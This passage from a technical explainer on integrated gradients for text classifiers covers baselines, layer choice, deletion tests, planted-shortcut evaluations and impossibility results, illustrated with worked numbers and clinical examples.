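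A BERT classifier was pretrained on texts in which MASK replaced a small share of the tokens, and fine-tuning on labelled examples usually leaves MASK out. A text made entirely of MASK tokens is therefore unusual for BERT too.

Training covered both ends of the path from MASK to the real token but not the blends in between, so Madsen and colleagues overstate when they say that the path runs through states that occurred in training.

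### Which layer receives the credit

For each token, BERT's embedding layer adds a word embedding, a position embedding and an embedding for the segment the token belongs to, such as the question or the text that contains the answer. It then normalises each token's sum by shifting and rescaling its values to a standard average and spread. An analyst can compute attributions for the word embeddings alone or for the layer's final output.

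These options can give different scores because normalisation changes the path. Points evenly spaced on a straight line before normalisation are generally no longer evenly spaced, or even on a straight line, after it. The options also differ in what a zero baseline removes. Zeros in the word embeddings remove the word but keep its position, while zeros in the finished output remove both.

Lightrun's *Relationship between LayerIntegratedGradients & configure_interpretable_embedding_layer* reproduces an exchange about this problem, which a Captum user ran into while following the BERT tutorial. For the word "What" in the question "What is important to us?", the full embedding layer gave a score of 0.3861. The separate scores for the word, segment and position embeddings were 0.02, −0.01 and 0.07, which add up to only 0.08.

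A Captum maintainer suggested two possible causes: normalisation and dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. Dropout is normally switched off when people compute explanations, so normalisation is the likelier cause. But the numbers don't have to match in any case, because completeness fixes the total over all tokens, not the total over the three parts of one token. The tutorial also normalises each set of scores separately, so the four numbers may not have been on the same scale.

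In a second exchange that Lightrun reproduces, another user reported that switching between the two options changed the scores of certain words "quite a bit" in some models.

At deeper layers, a position's score no longer reflects only that position's token. Suppose the first layer of the two-token model writes a1 into A's row and the product a2 × b1 into B's row, and the second layer adds the two rows to get the logit. For the real input, A's row holds 1 and B's row holds 4. With a baseline of zero, attributing to the first layer's output gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 4, whereas attributing to the embeddings gave 3 and 2. B's score now includes the whole product because the first layer wrote it into B's row. If the layer had written the product into A's row instead, the scores would be 5 and 0.

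In a real transformer, the row for "pain" may carry information from "chest" after a layer or two, so a high score for that row could be due to either word. In the extreme case, a classifier computes its logit only from the final row of the start marker, and attribution to the last layer's output assigns the whole difference in the logit from the baseline to the marker and zero to every word. A heatmap from a deep layer shows where the network holds information at that stage, and reading it as a ranking of words is misleading.

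### Methods that combine layers

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, propose Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, which scores tokens with integrated gradients at every transformer layer, using a zero baseline and 50 steps. It then computes how sensitive the class score is to each attention weight, the weight that one token's row gives to another when a layer mixes them. The method multiplies these sensitivities by the token scores, averages the results within each layer and multiplies the layers' tables together to produce a single table of how much each token influenced each position.

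Mersha and Kalita report that their explanations are more faithful than those of established methods, including integrated gradients. For text, however, they compared the highest-scored tokens with words that people had marked as reasons for a film review's rating, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Their deletion tests used images, where their method did better than integrated gradients. As they removed the most important patches, the average confidence was 0.215 with their method and 0.346 with integrated gradients.

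The combined scores also lose part of their meaning, because they preserve the total only approximately and no longer add up to a change in the logit. For a 12-layer BERT, the method needs about 600 forward and backward passes per text, compared with 50 for ordinary integrated gradients.

Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, use the similar name "Layer-wise Integrated Gradients" for a method that measures how much each token's row going into a layer contributes to each token's row coming out, rather than explaining a class score. Anyone reporting "LIG scores" should therefore specify which method they used. Suzuki et al. found that the baseline for the attention step mattered most, and that using the receiving token's own row as the baseline gave the best results. With that baseline, a token's contribution to itself is zero by construction, so they have to estimate it separately.

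### Paths that stay closer to real text

The straight path used by integrated gradients passes through embeddings that match no real token. The midpoint between PAD and "good", for example, is a list of numbers that the network never received in training, so the network's slopes there may be a poor guide to how it handles actual words. Researchers have proposed two main remedies.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words. For each token in the text, Discretized IG works as follows:

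1. Start at the token's embedding and list its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor. One version of the method takes the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in the next step, and another takes the one with the most numbers already between the token's and the baseline's.
3. Adjust any of the anchor's numbers that fall outside that range. The result is the next point on the path.
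4. Repeat the search from the anchor until the path has enough points, and end at the baseline.
5. At each point, multiply the slopes by the distance to the next point, then add everything up.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three models and three sets of film reviews, with PAD as the baseline. They report that it beat integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. People also ranked its highlights as better justifications of the prediction, though this ranking measures only how plausible the highlights seem to people.

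The paper also tested the method with anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary instead of chosen by search. On longer film reviews, masking the top tokens then changed the log of the predicted probability by −0.834 (lower is better), compared with −0.878 for the full method and −0.446 for integrated gradients. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on finding neighbouring words, which casts doubt on the explanation for these gains.

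The second remedy, Sequential IG, keeps the rest of the sentence intact. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* points out that the standard method blends all words with the baseline at once, which could give the intermediate sentences a very different meaning. Sequential IG handles one word at a time:

1. Replace one word with MASK and leave all the others as they are.
2. Follow a straight path from this masked sentence to the real one, so that only the one embedding changes.
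3. Average the slopes for that word, multiply them by the distance and add up the results.
4. Repeat for every word, then normalise the scores across the sentence.

The paper tested all three methods with both baselines. The table shows its deletion results for short film-review sentences, measured as the average fall in the predicted probability after masking the top 20% of tokens (higher is better).

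| Method | DistilBERT, PAD | DistilBERT, MASK | RoBERTa, PAD | RoBERTa, MASK | BERT, PAD | BERT, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized IG | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential IG | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.440 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Discretized IG beats the standard method in every column when the baseline is PAD and loses in every column when it is MASK. The results were the same on the other two sets of reviews. Discretized IG's original advantage therefore depended on the baseline, which removes much of the support for the idea that paths need to stay near real words.

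Sinha Roy and Kundu later found much larger approximation errors for Discretized IG than Sanyal and Ren had reported. For DistilBERT on the short sentences, they measured a median error of 33%, compared with the reported 3.7%. For BERT on longer reviews, the median was 110%. To reduce the error, the user has to insert extra points along the existing path, because adding more steps in Discretized IG also changes the path.

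Sinha Roy and Kundu's variant spaces its anchors evenly along the straight line and uses MASK as the baseline. It reached 0.389 on the deletion test for DistilBERT, compared with 0.248 for integrated gradients. But their figures for integrated gradients are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with PAD, so the comparison changes both the path and the baseline. In the table above, standard integrated gradients with MASK reaches 0.445 in a very similar test.

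Sequential IG has the best results in the table, but its integration is unnecessary for a heatmap. According to the paper, each word's attributions add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. A heatmap shows only this sum, so a program can get the same score, apart from approximation error, by masking the word and running the model once more, without gradients. In the two-token example with a zero baseline, Sequential IG gives 5 and 4, the same scores as deleting one token at a time. These add up to 9, although there are only 5 points to explain.

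Sequential IG is thus a slow way to mask single words, which makes its success on deletion tests less surprising. A 25-word sentence takes 1,250 forward and backward passes at 50 steps per word, while masking each word in turn takes 26 forward passes. Reducing the steps to 10 saves time but lowered the result for BERT from 0.392 to 0.373.

Aghababaei and colleagues found little benefit from Sequential IG in their study of agency. It improved on integrated gradients only for texts of up to about ten tokens, and only on one of the two deletion tests. It took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for integrated gradients. They used a zero baseline instead of MASK, and only 50 steps on three of their four datasets, so they did not test the method with the settings its inventor recommends.

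### Logit or probability

The choice of output can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two tokens have one-number embeddings a = 2 and b = 1.5, the baseline is zero, and the logit is a + b². Integrated gradients of the logit gives the first token a score of 2 and the second a score of 2.25. For the probability, the scores are about 0.28 and 0.21, so the first token ranks higher.

The tokens' ranking changes because the sigmoid flattens as the logit rises, so the same rise in the logit adds less to the probability towards the end of the path. The first token raises the logit at a constant rate, while the second raises it mostly near the end, where the probability is already high and barely changes. Explaining the probability therefore favours tokens that act early on the path. This timing comes from the method and is unrelated to the order of words in the text.

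Whether a baseline is neutral also depends on whether the output is a logit or a probability. The advice to look for an output near zero makes sense for a two-class model with a single logit, because a logit of 0 means that the model favours neither class. It makes little sense for probabilities, because a probability near 0 means that the model is almost certain of the other class.

The logit is usually better for comparing the evidence from different tokens, and Madsen and colleagues use it for Steerling-8B. The probability is better when a decision depends on it directly, for example when a hospital acts on every predicted risk above 20%.

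### What to report

To reproduce a set of scores, a reader needs the following details as well as the model and the text:

- the software version and the exact method, since several share a name
- the class, and whether the scores explain its logit or its probability
- the layer's name in the code, and whether the scores refer to its input or its output, which Captum's *Layer Attribution* lists as a setting
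- the baseline, the positions that keep their real tokens, and the model's output at the baseline
- which other inputs, such as the attention mask and the position numbers, stay fixed
- the path, the integration rule, the number of steps, and the convergence delta as a share of the output difference
- how the analyst combined the numbers into token or word scores, and whether the scores are normalised

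For the note about chest pain, the description could read, "We used layer integrated gradients in Captum to attribute the logit for a long stay to the output of the full embedding layer. The baseline replaced every token except the special markers with PAD, and we kept the attention mask and positions fixed. We used the Gauss-Legendre rule with 50 steps, and the convergence delta was below 1% of the logit difference. We summed the scores for each word and did not normalise them."

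Analysts should also repeat the calculation with at least one other reasonable baseline and publish all the rankings. If "troponin" ranks first with a PAD baseline but tenth with a MASK baseline, a cardiologist should know that before judging whether the ranking makes sense.

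## Whether the scores describe what the model uses

When two baselines give different rankings, an analyst needs to know which ranking describes the model better. The convergence delta doesn't show this, so analysts usually run a deletion test. Some researchers have instead trained models on data where they knew the right answer in advance, and others have worked out mathematically what such scores can show.

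### Measuring a ranking by deletion

A deletion test can remove tokens one after another, in the order of their scores, and record the model's output each time. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises the results as the average fall in the output:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σ_{i=1…N} [F(x) − F(x without the first i tokens)]

Here N is the number of tokens. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the highest-scored tokens are removed first, so higher values are better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first, and lower values are better because removing tokens that the model hardly used should barely change the output.

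Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, work through two small models with four features, each either present (1) or absent (0):

f1 = 0.2x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.1x3 + 0.4x4

f2 = 0.1x2 + 0.7x3 + 0.2x4

Both models output 1 when all four features are present. Each weight equals its feature's contribution, so ranking the features by weight is perfectly faithful.

| Model | Total fall after 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions, highest first | Comprehensiveness | Total fall, lowest first | Sufficiency |
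|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| f2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

Both rankings are correct, but the one for f2 scores better on each measure. This is because f2 depends mostly on one feature, so its output collapses sooner.

Normalised AOPC corrects for this by comparing each result with the lowest and highest that any order of deletion could reach for the same model and text:

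NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

The range is 0.50 to 0.75 for f1 and 0.35 to 0.90 for f2, so both perfect rankings get a normalised comprehensiveness of 1. Trying every order to find the range soon becomes impractical, since even 12 tokens have 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders. With BERT, this took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512.

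In one study, the highest reachable AOPC on short Yelp reviews was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model, so a result of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Normalising the scores often changed which model seemed to have the more faithful explanations, which casts doubt on eleven published studies that compared models without normalising. It mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a single model. An analyst choosing between baselines for one classifier can therefore use the plain AOPC, but a claim that a hospital's new model is easier to explain than its old one needs the normalised version.

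The AOPC depends only on how the scores rank the tokens. In the two-token example, integrated gradients gives tokens A and B scores of 3 and 2, while single deletions give them 5 and 4. Both methods get the same AOPC because both rank A first. The test therefore cannot show whether A matters slightly more than B or ten times as much.

How the analyst treats negative scores also matters. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde tried ranking tokens by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. With this ranking, deleting the top tokens could raise the predicted probability of dementia in all three of their dementia models, because many of those tokens had been lowering it.

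### Texts the model has never seen

The main objection to deletion tests is that a note with twenty words masked is unlike anything in the training data, so a changed prediction may only show that the model behaves erratically on strange input.

Edin and colleagues distinguish the main objection, that masked texts are unfamiliar to the model, from a weaker one, that such texts look like nonsense to people. They reply that the weaker objection should not count against a test of faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns the model, but they have no comparable answer to the main one. Normalising AOPC doesn't help, because its lowest and highest values come from equally strange texts. Edin and colleagues follow earlier advice to replace deleted tokens with MASK, but a classifier may rarely have encountered MASK during fine-tuning either.

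They also list the objection that a deletion test is itself a kind of attribution method, so a good result may only mean that two methods agree. The two-token example shows how this can happen, because the order that scores higher depends on how tokens are deleted. If deleting a token sets its embedding to (0, 0), deleting A lowers the logit by 5 points, deleting B lowers it by 4, and deleting both lowers it by 5. Starting with A then gives an AOPC of 5, and starting with B gives 4.5. If deleting a token replaces its embedding with (0, 1) instead, deleting A lowers the logit by 3 points, deleting B lowers it by 4, and deleting both still lowers it by 5. Starting with A then gives 4, and starting with B gives 4.5.

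Integrated gradients ranked A first with a baseline of (0, 0) and B first with a baseline of (0, 1). Each ranking does better than the other when the deletion test replaces inputs with that ranking's own baseline values. This may partly explain why MASK did better than PAD as a baseline in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, where the deletion test also used MASK. Repeating the test with a different replacement would show whether a ranking's advantage depends on this match.

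### Planting the answer in advance

With doctored texts like the film reviews in the first section, Bastings and colleagues avoided deletion by building classifiers whose most important tokens they already knew. Their full protocol, from 2021, works as follows:

1. Invent a shortcut, which is a rule that determines the label from tokens that don't occur in the original data.
2. Copy random texts from the dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and label each copy by the rule. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
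3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be right almost every time and the other only half the time.
5. Compute attributions for the model that learned the shortcut, and see how high the planted tokens rank.

They used sentences from film reviews (SST2, about 20 tokens each), full film reviews (IMDB, about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. Into each dataset they planted three shortcuts:

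- **Single token:** one planted token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label, but only if a further planted token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also added single planted tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not indicate the label. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. On the nine shortcut test sets, both averaged at least 99.9% accuracy. Their accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

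The protocol measures rankings in two ways. Precision at k is the share of the top k tokens that were planted, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If one token of a two-token shortcut ranks 1st and the other 40th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 40.

The tables give precision for the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts, in that order. "Gradient size" is the L2 norm of a token's slopes, and "gradient mean" is their average. The integrated gradients results use 100 steps.

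| Method, BERT | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient mean, logit | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| IG, zero, logit or probability | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
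| IG, MASK, logit | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| IG, MASK, probability | 0.48 / 0.37 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.34 / 0.48 | 0.27 / 0.27 / 0.29 |
| IG, PAD, logit | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
| IG, PAD, probability | 0.81 / 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.21 / 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.16 / 0.37 / 0.12 |

| Method, LSTM | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
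| Gradient size | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| IG, zero, logit | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| IG, zero, probability | 0.93 / 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.66 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.93 / 0.87 |
| IG, UNK, logit | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
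| IG, UNK, probability | 1.00 / 0.82 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.70 / 0.63 | 1.00 / 0.64 / 0.63 |
| IG, PAD, logit | 1.00 / 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.67 |

For BERT, the size of the plain gradient beat every setting of integrated gradients in nearly every test and never did worse. The best integrated gradients setting used MASK as the baseline and the logit as the output. On long film reviews, this setting ranked a single planted token first 99% of the time. In the token-in-context test, which planted two tokens, a reader going down its ranking would have had to check 110 tokens on average to find both, compared with 2 for gradient size.

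Explaining the logit gave better results than explaining the probability in every test with MASK. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps rarely made a difference.

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had the same precision on BERT as gradient times input, so averaging gradients along the path did not improve precision. BERT's normalisation step may be the cause. If the path starts before that step, shrinking every embedding by the same factor has almost no effect, because normalisation restores the original scale. The model then receives practically the same input at every point except the baseline itself, so the averaged gradients give the same token ranking as the gradients at the original input.

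For the LSTM, gradient size found only about half of the planted tokens in the two-token shortcuts, and integrated gradients usually did better. A method that works on one network can therefore fail on another that has learned the same rule.

Gradient size is never negative, so it can't show which class a token supports. The experiments used one training run per model and tokens that determined the label perfectly. Words in a clinical note are weaker and more ambiguous evidence, so the precision figures may not apply to them.

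### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have compared methods on ordinary text classifiers, mostly by deletion, and their results for integrated gradients vary widely. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) tested 14 methods on five datasets. Integrated gradients came second on two and between fourth and eighth on the others. On IMDB, masking its highest-scored tokens lowered the predicted probability by 0.350 on average, compared with 0.026 for its lowest-scored tokens, so the ranking clearly separated the tokens that mattered from those that didn't.

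*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the reverse with BERT on the same dataset. Removing the highest-scored tokens first left the model with a higher average output (2.70) than removing the lowest-scored first (1.98). The paper also compares each method's scores with leave-one-out, the effect of deleting one token at a time. For integrated gradients, the average correlation was −0.05 on film-review sentences and 0.00 on full reviews. The best method tested, a form of relevance propagation that passes the output back through the network layer by layer, reached 0.52 and 0.26.

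Two details make the near-zero correlations hard to interpret. You et al. rescaled the scores for each text to add up to one, which reverses every sign if the original total is negative. Leave-one-out also measures something different from integrated gradients, as the min(x1, x2) example showed, so some disagreement is expected even when both calculations are correct. Neither detail explains the poor deletion result. The two studies differed in their trained models, how they removed tokens and what output they measured, and any of these could have contributed.

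Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, included a random ranking as a control. To measure comprehensiveness, they removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens and averaged the fall in the predicted probability. They measured sufficiency differently from Edin and colleagues, by keeping only the top tokens and checking how much of the prediction remained. The table shows the comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better, for film reviews (SST-2) and for two tasks that ask how one sentence relates to another (MNLI and QNLI).

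| Model and ranking | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 |
| DeBERTa, random | 0.266 | 0.445 | 0.306 |
| DeBERTa, integrated gradients | 0.346 | 0.571 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2, random | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 |
| Llama 2, integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.448 | 0.336 |

Integrated gradients beat the random ranking in eight of nine cases, all but film reviews with Llama 2, a text generator adapted for classification. The researchers summed the absolute values in each token's row, so tokens that counted against the prediction could also rank high. The usual signed sum might have done better. Gradient times input, which needs only one backward pass, came within 0.03 of integrated gradients in every case.

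*DeepFaith* (2025) combined ten measures of faithfulness into an average rank, where lower is better. Integrated gradients ranked 3.3 and 4.9 on two tasks with LSTMs, but 5.6 and 5.9 on the same tasks with transformers. It also did better on the LSTM in the planted-shortcut results.

Attribution scores can do well on a deletion test even when they miss important words. In *DMDIntel* (2026), masking the tokens that integrated gradients scored highest caused large drops in accuracy on a dataset of hateful posts. But the paper also reports that the method often picked out a few toxic keywords and overlooked words that mattered because of their context.

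Some recent evaluations use the word "faithfulness" without testing it. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) rates integrated gradients highly for faithfulness on a film-review classifier. The criterion was whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction, judged by looking at bar charts of the scores, so the rating is about plausibility.

### Equally good results, different heatmaps

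Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) provide the medical example among these comparisons in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*. They explained a BERT-style classifier that judges whether a clinical study used rigorous methods. They chose 200 studies spread evenly over the range of predicted probabilities, so that many were hard cases, and computed scores for 80,901 tokens. For their version of the AOPC, they deleted positive and negative tokens separately and counted a fall in the probability as a success for positive tokens and a rise as a success for negative ones.

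Integrated gradients reached an AOPC of 0.225, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, reached 0.222. Both picked out sensible tokens such as "randomized" and "blind". Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to run its own masking experiments and assign scores, but its AOPC was below 0.03.

The scores from integrated gradients and SHAP had a correlation of only 0.367, even though their AOPC was almost the same. Integrated gradients was better at finding tokens that supported a verdict of "rigorous" (0.326 vs. 0.277), while SHAP was better at finding tokens that counted against it (0.037 vs. 0.026). An expert could see noticeably different heatmaps for the same study and have no reason, based on overall AOPC, to prefer either.

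Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde made a similar comparison for dementia. SHAP gave the same direction for only 11 of the 20 tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest, which is close to chance. A disagreement about direction is more serious than one about rank, because the same word appears as a sign of dementia in one heatmap and as a sign of health in the other.

The four methods in the first section disagree about "eastwood" partly because they measure different things. Gradient size, which ranked the name highest, measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the embedding, regardless of whether those changes raise or lower it. The other three methods measure support for a class. Integrated gradients ranked the name in the middle, while gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many randomly masked copies of the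 text.

Rankings can also differ because several are equally good. One of Edin and colleagues' models outputs 0.7 if x1 or x2 is present, plus 0.3 if x3 or x4 is present. Deleting the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the highest possible AOPC, 0.6, and so does the order 2, 1, 4, 3. Similarly, when a medical abstract contains both "randomized" and "randomly", either word may be enough for a classifier's prediction.

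### The case for integrated gradients

Defenders of integrated gradients can point out that its axioms exclude errors that other methods make. You et al. show this with the product x1 × x2 × x3 at the values 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24. A common relevance-propagation rule divides the output equally at each multiplication, so its scores depend on the order of multiplication even though the function is the same. Multiplying x1 by x2 first gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying x2 by x3 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 8 in either order.

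The result also held for two image classifiers that computed the same function in different ways. Their integrated gradients scores matched perfectly, while their relevance propagation scores had a correlation of 0.79. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom, but its scores were a poor guide to the effect of deletion and had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. On film-review sentences, the rule that breaks the axiom also did much better on deletion tests.

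The other argument is that integrated gradients usually beats a random ranking. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about the model, but any method that favours content words should also beat a random ranking, because random deletion is as likely to remove a comma or an article as an adjective.

Abbasi and colleagues also used a more demanding control, ranking tokens by the length of their embeddings, which tends to be greater for rarer words and doesn't depend on the prediction. On film reviews, this ranking scored 0.360 for DeBERTa and 0.299 for Llama 2, both higher than integrated gradients. Integrated gradients scored higher in the other seven comparisons. Reports of deletion tests should include a control like this one as well as the random ranking.

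### What no such score can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from a score about how the model would respond to a changed input. For example, would the output rise if this feature increased, or is the output insensitive to it? Their theorem, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2024, has three main premises:

- **Completeness:** the axiom behind the convergence delta.
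- **Linearity:** if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- **A rich class of models:** the model could have any behaviour near the input and a different, simple behaviour further away. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.

The baseline must also lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity.

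A single feature is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the real value is 2, and consider three possible models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | If x rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | The output stays the same |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | The output rises |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | The output falls |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 in each case, so we can't tell from the score which way the output will move. Conversely, two models can behave identically near the input but get different scores because they differ at the baseline.

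The theorem limits how accurate any rule can be if it uses only the score to decide whether the output would rise or fall. The rule's lowest chance of being right across models whose output rises, added to its lowest chance across models whose output falls, is at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. The same limit applies to any pair of behaviours a user might want to tell apart, including "sensitive" and "insensitive". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, an inference the theorem does not support.

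This describes the worst case, so trained networks could in principle be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images. They did not test text classifiers. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness for features inside a language model. Integrated gradients tracked the size of causal effects moderately well (a correlation of 0.26) but not their direction (−0.05).

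Other theorems assume correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores fail even for very simple functions that contain one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can have three desirable properties at once, including faithfulness and stability.

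Despite Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, scores are reliable for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. A user who knows more about the model than its scores may also be able to rule out the misleading cases. The theorem does not cover deletion, which moves a token all the way to its baseline, but the min(x1, x2) example shows that a score of zero can be wrong there too.

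It also doesn't rule out the most direct approach, changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten features for sensitivity, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, if the output never changes faster than the input. A clinician usually has a narrower question, such as whether the predicted length of stay depends on the troponin result in one note. An analyst can check this by changing "raised" to "normal" and comparing the two predictions, which takes one extra run and no attribution method.

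## Why single-token scores miss groups and order

Changing one word and rerunning the model shows that word's effect in that text, but many predictions depend on several words together, such as "not" and "bad" in a film review or two drugs in a patient's history. A list of token scores has no entry for a pair, so integrated gradients divides any joint effect among the individual tokens. Models that follow very different rules can therefore produce the same scores.

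### Different rules, same scores

Suppose two tokens each have the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The table shows four rules a model could follow, with each rule's output for each combination of tokens and its integrated gradients (IG) scores.

| Rule | Formula | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
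| Both needed | x1 × x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Each adds half | (x1 + x2) / 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Either is enough | x1 + x2 − x1 × x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Exactly one | x1 + x2 − 2 × x1 × x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Both x1 and x2 equal α all along the path. If the output requires both tokens, the slope for x1 is α, which averages 1/2. If each token adds half, the slope is 1/2 throughout. If either token is enough, the slope is 1 − α, which also averages 1/2. The same is true for x2, so each token scores 1/2 in all three cases.

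Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of bleeding from two tokens, warfarin (a blood thinner) and ibuprofen. If the predicted risk is above 0 only when both drugs are in the record, removing either one brings it down to 0. If either drug is enough to produce the same prediction, removing just one changes nothing. A pharmacist who sees both drugs highlighted equally can't tell which of these models she is looking at. Because she knows the combination is dangerous, she may well assume the model has learned this too.

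Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two tokens is present and 0 otherwise, a function known as XOR. At a fraction α of the way along the path, the slope for each token is 1 − 2α, which is positive on the first half, negative on the second, and 0 on average. Both tokens therefore get a score of 0, although removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1. A model of negative sentiment could behave like this if "not" and "bad" each counted as negative alone but cancelled out in "not bad". *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) demonstrated the problem on a neural network that had learned XOR. Integrated gradients gave the same scores to an input with both features on as to an input with both off.

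Negation in a clinical note is usually less symmetrical. Let n stand for "no" and p for "pain", and let the output be p − n × p, so that "pain" counts as evidence of a heart attack unless "no" appears with it. For a note that says "no pain", the output is correctly 0, but integrated gradients gives "pain" a score of 1/2 and "no" a score of −1/2. A cardiologist who sees "pain" coloured as evidence of a heart attack may conclude that the model missed the negation, even though it handled it correctly.

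The min(x1, x2) example, with an input of (1, 3), is another case where scores for individual inputs hide a joint effect. Suppose a model counts complete treatments, each of which requires one dose of each of two drugs. A patient who has received one dose of the first drug and three of the second has a count of 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to the first drug and Shapley values assign half to each, but neither result shows that the count would be 0 if either drug were missing.

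For a known pair, four runs of the model are enough to measure the interaction directly:

interaction = F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither)

The result is 1 when both tokens are needed, 0 when each adds half, −1 when either alone is enough and −2 when exactly one must be present. It is −1 for "no pain" and 1 for the two drugs. The formula is the two-token case of the Möbius transform, which splits an output into a separate effect for every token and every group. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that, under modest assumptions, this kind of split is the only complete account of the interactions in a model. As with any deletion, the numbers depend on what replaces an absent token.

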